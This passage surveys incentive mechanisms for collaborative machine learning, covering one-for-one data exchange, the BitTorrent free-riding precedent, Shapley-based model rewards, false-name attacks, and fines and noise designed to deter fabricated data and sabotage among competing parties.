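A developer does not benefit from understating its interest in data to make the others collect more, because the procedure then assigns it a lower total and it can receive from each partner only as much as it gives. Suppose one of the ten developers claims eight times its real cost, a lie that would have increased its net benefit under accuracy shaping. With one-for-one exchange, it collects only 1,160 points but also holds only 11,600, and its net benefit falls from a_opt − 0.0139 to a_opt − 0.0197.

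Without enforcement, the coordinator only makes recommendations, and a developer can gain by lying. In a counterexample by Hakim and colleagues, each data point costs 1 to collect. Holding 10 points is worth 100 to the first developer, and holding 8 is worth 20 to the second. If both are honest, the coordinator recommends that they collect 6 and 4, and the first developer's net benefit is 94. If the first claims to have no use for data, the coordinator recommends that the second collect all 8 points itself. The first then collects 5 points and swaps them for 5 of the second's, for a net benefit of 95. The example gives data no value below each developer's threshold, which the model's assumptions rule out, but the numbers stay the same if the value rises evenly up to the threshold.

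Partial enforcement requires little power, because whoever runs the exchange only has to count the data each developer contributes and withhold the others' data from any that contribute too little.

### More data or more benefit for participants

Under one-for-one exchange, ten identical developers collect 4,640 points each and their models fall 0.0093 short of a_opt. Under accuracy shaping, the rule of Karimireddy and colleagues, they collect 26,100 each and fall 0.0039 short. Accuracy shaping turns the whole gain from cooperation into extra data, whereas one-for-one exchange leaves it with the participants, who each collect less than half as much as they would alone. The difference grows with the number of participants. With 1,000 developers, each would collect 1,000 points under one-for-one exchange and almost 30,000 under accuracy shaping, for totals of one million and nearly 30 million.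 Developers should therefore be more willing to join a one-for-one exchange, but people outside it benefit less.

### The BitTorrent precedent

Millions of people have shared files under a similar rule using BitTorrent, a program that cuts a large file into pieces, which the people downloading the file then upload to each other. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003), written by the program's creator, describes how it chooses whom to upload to. By default, each user's program uploads to four others and reviews the choice every ten seconds, favouring those currently sending it data fastest. To find better partners, it also always uploads to one user regardless of what that user has sent, and picks a new one every 30 seconds.

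BitTorrent users contribute upload capacity, and capacity used for one peer is unavailable to others. In a one-for-one data exchange, a developer has to put effort into collecting a data point but can then trade that same point to every partner. BitTorrent is also less strict, since users need to give nothing in return for the trial uploads or for data from seeders, users who have the complete file and stay online to upload it.

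Free riders can download files using only these gifts. Locher, Moore and colleagues, in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, built BitThief, a program that downloads entire files without contributing any real data, even when there are no seeders. Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, modified an ordinary BitTorrent program so that it never uploaded and connected to far more users than normal, which brought it more gifts. It finished sooner than an unmodified program running alongside it in 12 of 15 public downloads, although they tried each download only once.

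They also ran controlled tests with about 300 downloaders. Without free riders, the average download took 741 seconds. When 10% of the downloaders were free riders, the free riders took 823 seconds on average and the others 872. At 60%, the free riders took 1,720 seconds and the others 1,581. Free riders thus finished sooner than the others only when there were few of them, and free riding slowed everyone down.

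Even users who contribute can exploit the rule. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues found that all users upload more than they need to be served. Their program, BitTyrant, chooses its partners carefully and uploads just enough to each to keep the exchange going. For a user with an upload capacity of one megabit per second, it increased download speed by a median of 70%.

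Yet most people did not take advantage of these weaknesses. *On the Impact of Practical P2P Incentive Mechanisms on User Behavior* (Anagnostakis, Harmantzis et al., 2006) examined 700 groups of users, with each group sharing one file. In every group, at least half of the users uploaded about as much as they downloaded. Some 17% uploaded more than twice what they downloaded, and about 10% contributed almost nothing. Another 10% or so downloaded at least twice what they uploaded and left as soon as they had finished. The researchers suspect that many of the cooperative users never changed the program's settings. Companies deciding whether to give valuable data to a rival are unlikely to accept default settings without checking them.

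Some BitTorrent communities added their own, stricter rules. Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, observed 508,269 users in five communities in late 2009. Three were private and recorded what each member uploaded. One of these, PolishTracker, required members to keep uploading each file for 48 hours or until they had uploaded as much as they had downloaded, and expelled those who ignored warnings. Median download speeds were three to five times higher in the private communities than in the public ones. More than 43% of users in the private communities stayed as seeders for over a day, compared with 13% and 20% in the two public ones. In the one private community where the researchers examined data flows, almost all data came from seeders after about two hours, so BitTorrent's built-in rule of reciprocity had little effect.

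Part of this difference may come from the members of the private communities, who joined by invitation and more often had connections that others could reach. Still, these communities relied on much the same method as partial enforcement, in which a central record tracks contributions and members who fall below a minimum lose access. One-for-one exchange also removes the gifts that free riders rely on. However, it gives newcomers with no data no help in starting, whereas BitTorrent's trial uploads give new users their first pieces.

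### Partners of very different size

A large collector gains little from small partners. Suppose only two developers take part, one with the usual costs and one with costs eight times as high. In the best equilibrium, the high-cost developer collects 1,984 points and holds 3,969 after the exchange, while the low-cost developer collects 8,016 and holds 10,000. The low-cost developer's model is no better than if it had worked alone, and the developer saves only 0.002 in data costs. Together they collect 10,000 points, compared with the 12,500 they would have collected separately.

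Meanwhile, the high-cost developer's shortfall in accuracy falls from 0.040 to 0.032, so the leader's advantage shrinks from 0.020 to 0.012. Accuracy shaping would have eliminated this lead. But a carmaker might lose more from a smaller lead than it saves on test drives, and Hakim and colleagues' model does not include the loss of customers to a rival.

### Who may trade, and what counts as a point

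Some pairs of organisations cannot exchange data. Two competitors may refuse to deal with each other, or the law may bar a university from giving data to a company. Hakim and colleagues model these cases as a network in which each developer swaps only with its neighbours. The game is then no longer supermodular, and there may be no equilibrium that everybody prefers.

In one example, a developer wants 21 points and has two neighbours. If the neighbours collect 5 and 8 points, it has to collect 8 itself. If the first neighbour increases its collection to 50, the developer needs to collect only 7, so the second neighbour receives 7 points from it instead of 8. The first neighbour's extra effort thus hurts the second, even though the two do not trade with each other. An adapted procedure still finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and developers still have no reason to lie under full enforcement.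 The same is true when developers collect so few points that only whole numbers make sense.

The contract also treats every data point as equally useful. Two hospitals in the same city may hold records of the same patients, and each would have to give a record for every one it received, including those it already had. A hospital with scans of a rare disease would get one routine scan for each of them. Fabricated points are a greater danger, because a developer in a group of ten could get nine genuine points for a single fake. Hakim and colleagues assume that all data is genuine and that no two developers collect the same points.

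The contract also does not govern what a developer does with the data it receives. A hospital that trades with both a university and a company could pass the university's records on to the company, even presenting them as its own, although the law forbids the university and the company from exchanging data directly. For example, the hospital could collect 5,000 records, swap them for 5,000 of the university's, and then offer all 10,000 to the company in return for 10,000 new ones. The company would notice the duplicate records if it also traded with the university, but the law meant to protect the university's data prevents it from doing so.

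## Models graded by each party's contribution

One-for-one exchange gives a party no extra credit for more useful data. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much each party's data contributes to a joint model and rewards that party with a model of matching quality. The parties send their data to a trusted server, which trains a separate model for each of them. The rewards are models rather than money because many parties want better predictions more than payment and may not have the money to pay others.

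### Valuing data by information gain

A server could value a dataset by training a model on it and measuring the model's accuracy on test cases, but the parties would first have to agree on the cases. Sim and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that predict diabetes, one of which cares most about female patients and the other about young ones. They therefore use information gain, the amount by which data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters θ:

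v(C) = H(θ) − H(θ | data of C)

Here C is any group of parties and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a model estimates a single number from noisy measurements, and the initial uncertainty is as large as the noise in one measurement, the information gain from n measurements is ½ ln(1 + n). This is 1.2 for 10 measurements, 2.3 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000. Data similar to what the group already has adds less than data of a new kind.

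Sim and colleagues also valued the same datasets by predictive accuracy on ten different sets of test cases. The parties' shares varied widely from set to set, and parties whose data differed most from the test cases received much lower values.

### From Shapley values to models

The server calculates each party's Shapley value from the information gain of every group of parties. If two parties have identical datasets, each worth 6 alone and 6 together, each party has a Shapley value of 3, whereas the measure in the Berkeley agenda would give both zero.

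Shapley values add up to the value of the whole group's data, so if the server returned models worth these amounts, usually nobody would get the full model. The server could multiply all the values by the same factor, so that the largest contributor gets the full model, but this can leave others worse off than they would be alone. In an example by Sim and colleagues, one party's data is worth 7, the other's 5 and both together 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3, and scaling them up gives models worth 8 and 4.8, so the second party gets less than the 5 it could have had by itself.

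Their solution is an adjustable exponent ρ between 0 and 1. Party i, with Shapley value φ_i, receives a model worth

r_i = (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ · v(N)

where φ_max is the largest Shapley value and v(N) is the value of everyone's data. With ρ = 1, the models' values are proportional to the Shapley values. A smaller ρ brings the weaker models closer to the full one, and with ρ = 0 everybody gets the full model, as in simple pooling. In the example, any exponent up to 0.92 leaves the second party no worse off than alone.

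For example, three hospitals, A, B and C, might have data worth 6, 5 and 2 on their own. A and B have similar patients, so their data together is worth only 7. C's patients are different, and its data adds 2 to any group, so A and C together have data worth 8, B and C have 7, and all three have 9. A hospital's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join. A adds 6 in the three orders where it joins before B and 2 in the other three, so its value is 4. B adds 5 when it joins before A and 1 when it joins after, so its value is 3. C always adds 2, so its value is 2.

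| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model returned, ρ = 1 | 9 | 6.75 | 4.50 |
| Model returned, ρ = 0.5 | 9 | 7.79 | 6.36 |

When the exponent ρ is 1, all three parties do better than they would alone, but B and C could leave together and each have a model worth 7. When ρ is 0.5, B gets a model worth more than 7, so it has no reason to leave. The arrangement is core-stable for any ρ up to 0.87.

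A gets the full model either way, so a lower exponent harms it only if the other hospitals are its competitors. A lower exponent also weakens the incentive to contribute. If a party's Shapley value falls by half relative to the largest, its model loses half its value with ρ = 1, but only 29% with ρ = 0.5.

### Adding noise

To give B a model worth 6.75, the server trains on B's records unchanged and adds random noise to the outcomes in A's and C's records, such as measurements of how a disease progressed. It searches for the amount of noise that brings the information gain to 6.75. The model would be worth 9 without noise and 5, the value of B's data alone, with unlimited noise. B cannot improve the model by retraining it on its own records, because the model already uses them in full.

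The parties do not see the joint model during training, so, unlike under RealFM, they cannot keep a better copy than they earned. But they have to trust the server with their raw data.

### What the experiments found

Sim and colleagues first used artificial data, with 250 points for each of three parties. One party's data covered the whole range of an important input, and the others' covered half each. The Shapley values were 34.6, 29.2 and 30.8, so with the exponent ρ set to 1, the models would be worth 94.6, 80.0 and 84.2. All three parties did better than they would have alone, but the two with half the range each could have done better still by leaving and working together. The researchers removed this advantage by lowering ρ.

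They also divided real records of 442 diabetes patients and of 20,640 Californian houses among three parties in many ways. Most parties received a model that predicted better than one trained on their own data, but in around 15% of cases it predicted worse. Information gain is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy, especially when the type of model does not suit the data. On the diabetes data with ρ = 0.5, predictions improved in 388 of at most 750 cases with a poorly chosen model, compared with 631 with a suitable one.

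In a test with ten parties and 5,000 artificial data points, most models returned with ρ = 0.5 were nearly as accurate as the full model, because noisier data was enough to train an accurate model. A party that contributes little therefore gives up little accuracy, which restores the incentive to free ride. Sim and colleagues suggest a higher ρ for such cases.

### Equal gains for every pair

Even when every party gains, one may depend on another much more than the other depends on it. With ρ = 1, B's participation raises the value of A's model from 8 to 9, but A's participation lowers the value of B's from 7 to 6.75. Filter and colleagues call an arrangement mutually fair if any two members of a group gain equally from each other's participation:

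M_i(C) − M_i(C without j) = M_j(C) − M_j(C without i)

where M_i(C) is the value of the model that party i receives in group C. Shapley shares of a sum of money already have this property, but scaling them up destroys it. Filter and colleagues prove that no single exponent can restore it in general.

Their mechanism starts with single parties, which keep the value of their own data, and works up to larger groups. In each group, one party gets the full model and the equation determines what the others get. Among the hospitals, A and B as a pair would get 7 and 6, A and C would get 8 and 4, and B and C would get 7 and 4. When all three take part, A, B and C get 9, 8 and 6. A and B each gain 1 from the other's participation, while A and C each gain 2 from the other's, as do B and C. No group of these hospitals would do better by leaving.

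Filter and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that is mutually fair, gives at least one member of every group the full model and leaves outsiders with the value of their own data. It also leaves no party worse off than it would be alone and gives equal rewards for equal contributions. The proof requires only that more data never lowers a group's value, and the parties do not have to agree on an exponent.

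However, a newcomer can still make a member worse off. In one of their examples, parties 2, 3 and 4 together have data worth 9, and party 2 gets a model worth 7. When party 1 joins, the total stays at 9, but party 2's model falls to 5 because the others no longer need its data. Party 2 would therefore benefit from keeping party 1 out, although nobody else loses by admitting it.

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, measure a party's contribution by the percentage by which it improves a group's model instead of the amount. They argue that raising accuracy from 10% to 20% should earn more than raising it from 90% to 92%. The ordinary Shapley value already gives more credit for a gain of ten points than for a gain of two, though they mistakenly claim it does the opposite. Their measure can also disadvantage small contributors.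 With ρ = 1, C's model would be worth 2.96 instead of 4.50, because A and B get much of their credit from the orders in which they join C's small dataset.

### Copies, invented outcomes and false names

Sim and colleagues assume that the parties are honest, and their valuation is easy to exploit if they are not. It treats a copied record as a new, independent observation. In the one-number model above, a party that submits 100 measurements twice raises its information gain from 2.31 to 2.65, although it has added no information. For linear regression, the formula is

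v = ½ ln |I + Σ₀XᵀX/σ²|

where X contains the inputs, such as patients' ages and blood pressure, Σ₀ is the initial uncertainty and σ² is the noise. The outcomes do not appear in it. If the noise level is fixed, a hospital that invents its patients' outcomes gets as much credit as one that measures them, so the server needs a separate test for fabricated data.

A party can also take part under several names. If B submits its dataset under two names, its combined Shapley value rises from 3 to 3.67, and A's falls from 4 to 3.33. B would gain if the server paid out the shares in money. But each of B's names has a Shapley value of only 1.83, so with ρ = 1 B would receive two models worth 4.95 each instead of one worth 6.75. The values of the two models do not simply add up as two payments would, so false names are mainly a danger where money is involved. B might still be able to cancel out some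 of the noise by combining two noisy models.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying data raises a party's total payment under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value, which averages a party's added value over all groups instead of all orders of joining. B's Banzhaf value is 3 under one name and 1.5 under each of two names. Banzhaf values may not add up to the value of the whole group's data, which is a drawback for dividing money but not for grading models, because the server rescales the values.

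A party can also increase its reward by splitting its dataset between false names, without copying any data. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) give an example in which a model needs data from two parties to work, so each gets half the reward. If one party splits its data between two names and the model needs both parts, each of the three names gets a third, so that party gets two thirds. They prove that no rule can always give each reported name its exact Shapley share and also prevent parties from gaining by using false names.

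Their remedy groups similar records and calculates Shapley values for the groups. In simulations with eight data providers, one that copied its data and spread it over several names received 1.74 times its honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with grouping. For a provider that only split its data into three parts, grouping made no difference (1.60 and 1.61 times), because the parts have no records in common. The server would need other evidence that the three accounts belong to the same provider. A strict similarity threshold of 0.95 or more worked for photographs but failed for news articles, and in the simulations a loose threshold of 0.85 made splitting more profitable by merging the data of unrelated providers.

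*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) solves the splitting problem by valuing each data point separately and adding up the values of each party's points. A party's total is then the same however it divides its data among names. Unlike grouping, this method does not deal with copied records.

### Valuation when the data stays with its owners

Valuing points separately gives the parties a new way to cheat if they keep their data and take part in the training themselves. To calculate the values, the server has the parties train repeatedly on parts of their data, and it cannot check what they use. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest party uses more data than requested when a good result would raise its value, and spoils its data when a bad result would raise it. In tests with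 three parties, the attack raised the cheater's Shapley value by 106% on bank marketing data, 139% on flat rentals and 210% on health data.

Zheng and colleagues respond with Truth-Shapley, which bases each party's value only on training runs that use its whole dataset. With this method, the attack had no effect. They prove that honesty is a party's best choice if it believes that its full, genuine dataset makes the joint model as good as possible. This remedy conflicts with Lee and colleagues' method, which values a party using training runs on parts of its data. A server that holds all the data can use Lee and colleagues' method, but one that relies on the parties to train has to accept some risk of false names or sabotage. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) combines rewards for honest data with fair grading, but it also assumes that each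 source submits only one dataset.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Exact Shapley values require a value for every possible group of parties, which means 1,023 groups for ten parties and over a million for 20. Sim and colleagues estimated the values for ten parties from 3,000 random samples. They also used models for which a formula gives the information gain. In their test on data about Californian houses, the neural network was already trained on 60% of the data, which they treated as public, and they used the parties' data only to retrain its last layer. The mechanism for mutual fairness also goes through every group. Lee and colleagues' method needs a number of training runs roughly proportional to the number of data points, which is still far too many for a large model.

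### Who would join, and who would stay

The scheme takes the parties' existing data as given, whereas accuracy shaping accounts for the cost of collecting data. The largest contributor already gets the full model, so it has no more reason to collect further data than under simple pooling. Smaller contributors do, because contributing more data gets them a better model.

Parties may also wait to see whether others join. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) proposes giving better models to those who contribute early, because they risk getting nothing if the project fails and because their data encourages others to follow.

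A hospital can receive a lower grade because of patient privacy rules it cannot change. In experiments in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), a party that weakened its privacy protection raised its own Shapley value and lowered those of others. A hospital with strict rules would therefore get a worse model than one with similar data and weaker protection. It might still stay if that model is better than any it could build outside the collaboration, but core stability in this scheme considers only the value of the models, not the disadvantage of competing against a party with a better one.

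## Catching fabricated data and spoiled updates

Accuracy shaping, one-for-one exchange and grading by information gain all assume the data is genuine. Hakim and colleagues call fabricated data an open problem for one-for-one exchange and suggest building statistical checks into the exchange.

Parties submit false data for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is to save money. Made-up scans cost nothing, and a party that submits them only wants the reward, so it will stop once faking costs it more than collecting. The other is rivalry. A company that competes with the other participants may want their models to be bad, and may accept some loss of its own to achieve this. (A firm may also be tempted to declare less data than it has, as *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) points out, because it keeps its own copy in any case.)

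### Why counting points invites fakes

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, study the first motive in a simple setting. Several parties want to estimate the same unknown average, such as the mean drop in blood pressure that a drug produces. Each measurement costs c, and measurements scatter around the true average with variance σ². A party's penalty is its squared error plus what it spends on data. For a party that works alone with n measurements, this is

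σ²/n + cn

If measurements have a variance of 100 and cost 0.01 each, a party working alone does best with 100 measurements. Its squared error and its costs are then both 1, for a total penalty of 2. If nine parties pool their data, the sum of their penalties is lowest when each collects about 33 measurements, 300 in total. Each party's penalty is then 0.67, half from error and half from cost.

This plan is not an equilibrium. A party that measures nobody still receives the other eight parties' 267 measurements, and its penalty falls to 0.375. The server could refuse the pool to any party that submits fewer than 33 points, but a party can submit 33 fake points, receive the pool and remove the fakes before calculating its own estimate. Its penalty is again 0.375. The other parties do not know which points are fake, so they keep them. If the fakes are off by 9 on average, they shift the other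 parties' estimates by 1 and raise the squared error of those estimates from 0.33 to about 1.3.

Suppose the server also compares each party's average with the average of 33 points from the others, and accepts any difference of up to two standard deviations. This test would catch fakes that are off by 9. But a party can measure 20 patients, fit a bell curve to the results and draw the missing 13 points from that curve. It would pass about 89% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest party, and save 40% of its costs.

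### Noise that grows with the gap

Chen and colleagues replace the pass mark with a gradual penalty. For each party in turn, the server pools the measurements of the other eight and draws 33 of them at random, as many as one party should supply. The party receives these 33 unchanged. The server adds random noise to the remaining 233 before handing them over, and the variance of this noise is

α² · (average of the party's submission − average of the 33 clean points)²

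Nobody knows the true average, so the server measures the gap between the submission and the clean points instead. It calculates the constant α from the number of parties, the cost and the variance. With nine parties, α is about 9.9. The server also tells the party how strong the noise is, and the party should then weight each point in inverse proportion to its variance.

A party that invents all its data now does worse than it would alone. Its invented average may be very far from the truth, in which case the noisy points are useless. The 33 clean points alone leave a squared error of 3, compared with a penalty of 2 from working alone. Padding a small dataset does not help either, because the noise depends on the submission's average, not its size. A party that measures 20 patients saves 0.13 in costs but loses 0.18 in accuracy, however many invented points it adds.

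Chen and colleagues prove that collecting 33 points and submitting them honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and that no party does worse than it would alone. They also prove that the total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. For the nine parties, their formulas give the following:

| Arrangement | Points from each | Squared error | Penalty of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
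| Simple pooling in equilibrium, work split evenly | 11 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Noise that grows with the gap | 33 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Joint optimum | 33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The check also makes the data less useful to honest parties. Two honest averages of 33 measurements typically differ by about 2.4 by chance, which is enough to make each noisy point worth only about a seventh of a clean one. With nine parties, this loss cancels the benefit of the extra data, leaving the parties no better off than under simple pooling with free riding. The mechanism becomes useful in larger groups. With 100 parties, the joint optimum is a penalty of 0.2 each, so the guarantee limits each party's penalty to 0.4, compared with about 1 under simple pooling. With four parties or fewer, the server adds no noise and the mechanism is the same as simple pooling.

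Much of the inefficiency arises because parties calculate their own estimates and can partly correct for the noise. If the server instead installs the finished estimate on each party's devices, as some federated learning systems do with models, a variant of the mechanism can bring the total penalty arbitrarily close to the minimum.

### From averages to text and images

Checking parties against one another is an older and more general idea than this mechanism. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) pays each data provider according to the mutual information between its data and everybody else's, which measures how much one dataset helps to predict the other. Altering a dataset cannot increase this information, so a provider cannot raise its expected payment by tampering if the others are honest. However, mutual information is symmetric, so two providers would always receive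 equal payments, even if one had much more data, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* points out.

Comparing averages is too crude for most training data, because a set of fake images can have the right average brightness. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead. The Cramér–von Mises test is a standard way to judge whether two sets of numbers come from the same source. For each value t, it finds the share of each set at or below t and squares the difference between the two shares, then adds up these squares across the values of t.

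To score a party's submission in the new mechanism, the server picks one test point at random from the other parties' data. It uses the submission to predict what share of the others' remaining points lies at or below the test point. The party's loss is the squared error of this prediction. If the prediction is 43% and the true share is 40%, the loss is 0.0009. The server can reward low losses with payments or with access to more of the others' data.

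For text and images, the server first runs each item through a neural network that describes it with several hundred numbers. It then calculates a loss for each number and averages the losses.

The exact version requires the server to know in advance how likely each possible data distribution is. The server can then make the best prediction that the submission allows, so a party can only worsen its expected loss by changing its data. Honesty is therefore an exact equilibrium, and more genuine data always lowers the expected loss. But nobody can write down such probabilities for photographs or sentences, so the practical version uses the share of the party's own points at or below the test point as its prediction. The server may add some of the other parties' data to the party's own to make the prediction more stable.

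The guarantee for the practical version is weaker than it sounds. Clinton and colleagues prove that lying cannot lower a party's expected loss by more than

¼ · (1/a + 1/b)

where a is the number of points behind the prediction and b is the number of points it is compared with. But an honest party's expected loss is never larger than this amount either, and a loss cannot fall below zero. The theorem would therefore hold even if a clever fake could eliminate the loss entirely.

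Fitting a model to real points can defeat this version. Suppose the data follows a bell curve of known width and the server adds none of the others' data to the submission. A party that fits the curve to its real points and submits a huge sample from it cuts by about 45% the part of its expected loss that comes from its own data, because the fitted curve is smoother than the raw points and closer to the truth. The party could collect about 45% less data and still score as well as an honest one. Nobody has such an exact formula for text or images, so success there depends on how good the available generators are.

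### How the new test compared with standard ones

Clinton and colleagues compared their mechanism with three standard measures of the difference between two datasets: the ordinary Cramér–von Mises test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of each dataset at or below that value) and the difference in averages. In one simulation, the data were flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and a party added fake flips that were either fair or had the bias it had estimated. Each standard measure gave a lower loss for at least one of these fakes than for honest data, while the exact version of the new mechanism penalised both. In another simulation, a party inserted fake points between its real ones, which only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test failed to catch.

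For text, the researchers used sentences from a collection of questions about articles. One party doubled its dataset with sentences that a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, had written in imitation of the real ones. For images, they did the same with photographs of flowers and a small image generator. These are the average losses for a party with 2,500 real sentences or 1,000 real photographs:

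| Measure | Text, honest | Text, half fake | Images, honest | Images, half fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanism (practical version) | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.0127 | 0.0309 | 0.0290 | 0.0738 |
| Ordinary Cramér–von Mises | 0.161 | 3.276 | 0.146 | 4.548 |
| Difference in averages | 0.0015 | 0.0069 | 0.0157 | 0.0896 |

All four measures penalised the fakes. The new mechanism multiplied the loss by about 16 for both text and images, while the ordinary Cramér–von Mises test multiplied it by 20 for text and 31 for images. The experiments therefore give no reason to prefer the new mechanism on realistic data. Only its exact version has an advantage, and nobody can run that version on such data. Both generators had only about a billion parameters, and much larger models may well produce fakes that none of these measures would catch.

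### When rivals gain from each other's errors

A party that fakes data to save money still wants the joint result to be good. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study parties that also want the others to fail, such as firms that compete for customers by offering the best recommendations. Each party's reward is

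(average squared error of its rivals) − λ · (its own squared error)

The number λ measures how much the party cares about its own accuracy compared with damage to the others. The parties already have their data, so collection costs don't matter. Each party sends the server an average, to which it may add random noise or a deliberate shift. The server returns the average of all the averages it receives.

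If nine parties have 33 measurements each, again with a variance of 100, and all are honest, each party's squared error is 0.33. If one party adds noise with a standard deviation of 9 to its average, its rivals' squared error rises by 1, to 1.33. The saboteur knows what it added and subtracts the effect from the server's reply, so its own error remains 0.33 and its reward increases by 1.

The others can defend themselves by relying less on the server's reply and more on their own data. But as long as they give the reply any weight, each party can increase its reward by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which all parties keep their distortions finite. Cooperation then becomes useless, although honest cooperation would cut everyone's error to one ninth.

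An appendix to their paper considers parties that limit the noise they add, perhaps because extreme numbers would look implausible. Each party then adds as much noise as the limit allows. If the limit equals the natural uncertainty of a party's own average, each party's squared error is 0.6. That is nearly twice the error under honest sharing, but much lower than the error of 3 that each could achieve alone with 33 data points.

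### Side payments and noisy replies

Dorner and colleagues' first remedy is to fine each party in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average message, and to share each fine equally among the other parties. Party i's net payment is

C · (m_i − m̄)² − average of C · (m_j − m̄)² over all other parties j

where m_i is its message, m̄ is the average of all messages and C sets the size of the fines. The payments add up to zero, and honest parties with similar data can expect to pay nothing on balance.

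With nine parties, honesty is an equilibrium if C exceeds 1/63, or about 0.016. At C = 0.02, the saboteur in the example gains 1 from its rivals' errors but pays 1.26 on average. A party benefits from joining if it cares about its own error at least a seventh as much as its rivals' average error. The method assumes that parties can weigh money against accuracy and damage on a single scale.

When payments are impossible, the server can instead add noise to its reply, with more noise for parties whose messages lie far from the average. This resembles Chen and colleagues' mechanism, except that the server compares each message with the average of all messages.

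Dorner and colleagues found an error in the original proof for this method while using a large language model to try to rewrite their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A noisy reply harms only a party that uses it, so a saboteur can ignore the reply, rely on its own 33 points and send arbitrarily inaccurate numbers. Its squared error stays at 3, while its rivals' squared errors grow without limit.

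The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every party gives the reply at least a little weight, though this weight can be tiny if C is large enough. Noisy replies thus restrain a party that insists on some improvement in its own estimate, but not one that mainly wants to do harm. Chen and colleagues' mechanism would also fail against such a party, because its only punishment is worse data. Side payments avoid this problem because a saboteur has to pay whether or not it reads the reply.

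### Spoiled updates in real training

In federated learning, the server can fine parties for deviating updates in every training round. Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough fines keep the noise any party wants to add as low as the designer chooses, whatever the other parties do. The proof assumes a well-behaved training problem with a single best solution, and training a neural network is not such a problem. The proof also covers only parties that add random noise, not those that push the model in a chosen direction.

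The researchers tested the payments on two neural networks. One learned to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, a collection sorted by writer, and the other learned to classify the sentiment of Twitter messages. Each writer or Twitter user counted as a party, and three randomly chosen parties sent updates in each of 10,650 rounds. A third of the parties added noise. Their simulated reward was the joint model's error (measured as cross-entropy loss) minus their net payments, so apart from the payments, they gained from a worse model.

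Without sabotage, the models reached 86% accuracy on FeMNIST and 68% on Twitter. On FeMNIST, a noise level of 9 raised the model's loss by 0.042, and fines with C = 0.00005 were enough to make adding that noise unprofitable. Even with fines four times as high, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average over ten runs.

The Twitter model was more sensitive to noise. A noise level of 5 already raised its loss by 0.079, so deterring sabotage took larger fines. At the highest setting, C = 0.002, one in ten honest parties paid more than 0.034, over 40% of the 0.079 increase. Dorner and colleagues consider such payments unfair to individuals because they depend largely on luck, and recommend the method only for firms.

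They also tried a common defence in which the server uses the median of the updates instead of the average. It helped, but saboteurs could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Fines also worked when the server used the median.

### When several parties lie together

These methods judge each party's contribution by comparing it with the others', so they depend on the others being honest. This dependence is unavoidable in exchanges without money. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* that, apart from trivial cases, no mechanism for such exchanges makes honest reporting the best choice regardless of what the others do. If everyone else submits the same kind of fake data, a genuine dataset looks fake.

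Chen and colleagues describe a harmless example in which all parties add the same constant to their data and subtract it from their final estimates. Everyone still gets the right answer, and nobody has a reason to stop. An honest newcomer who did not know the constant would get a wrong answer and a lot of noise.

Coordinated lies can also be profitable. Suppose several of the nine competitors shift their averages by the same amount in the same direction, then correct their own results. Their shifts add up, but each competitor is penalized only for its own distance from the average. To deter two colluders, C has to be above 0.09, more than five times the level that deters a single liar. For three it has to be above 0.33, and for four above 1.8.

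No value of C can deter five colluders. If five parties shift their averages by 9, the overall average moves by 5. The colluders are then 4 away from it and the honest parties 5 away, so the honest parties pay the colluders. Dorner and colleagues expect their payments to withstand small coalitions and acknowledge the problem with large ones, but in this example deterring even two colluders requires much higher fines. High fines expose honest parties to large random payments. At C = 1.8, an honest party's payment would have a standard deviation of about 7, although cooperation only lowers its squared error from 3 to 0.33.

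Other work on peer comparison has the same limit. The rewards in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) resist several forms of collusion, but only if not everyone can take part. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that rewards parties when their answers are related more often than chance would explain. The answers may be labels for a shared set of images, or the direction in which each number in the model should change. If a party reverses every answer, its answers are still closely related to everyone else's. In an experiment, one party that did this made the joint model worse and still received its full reward.

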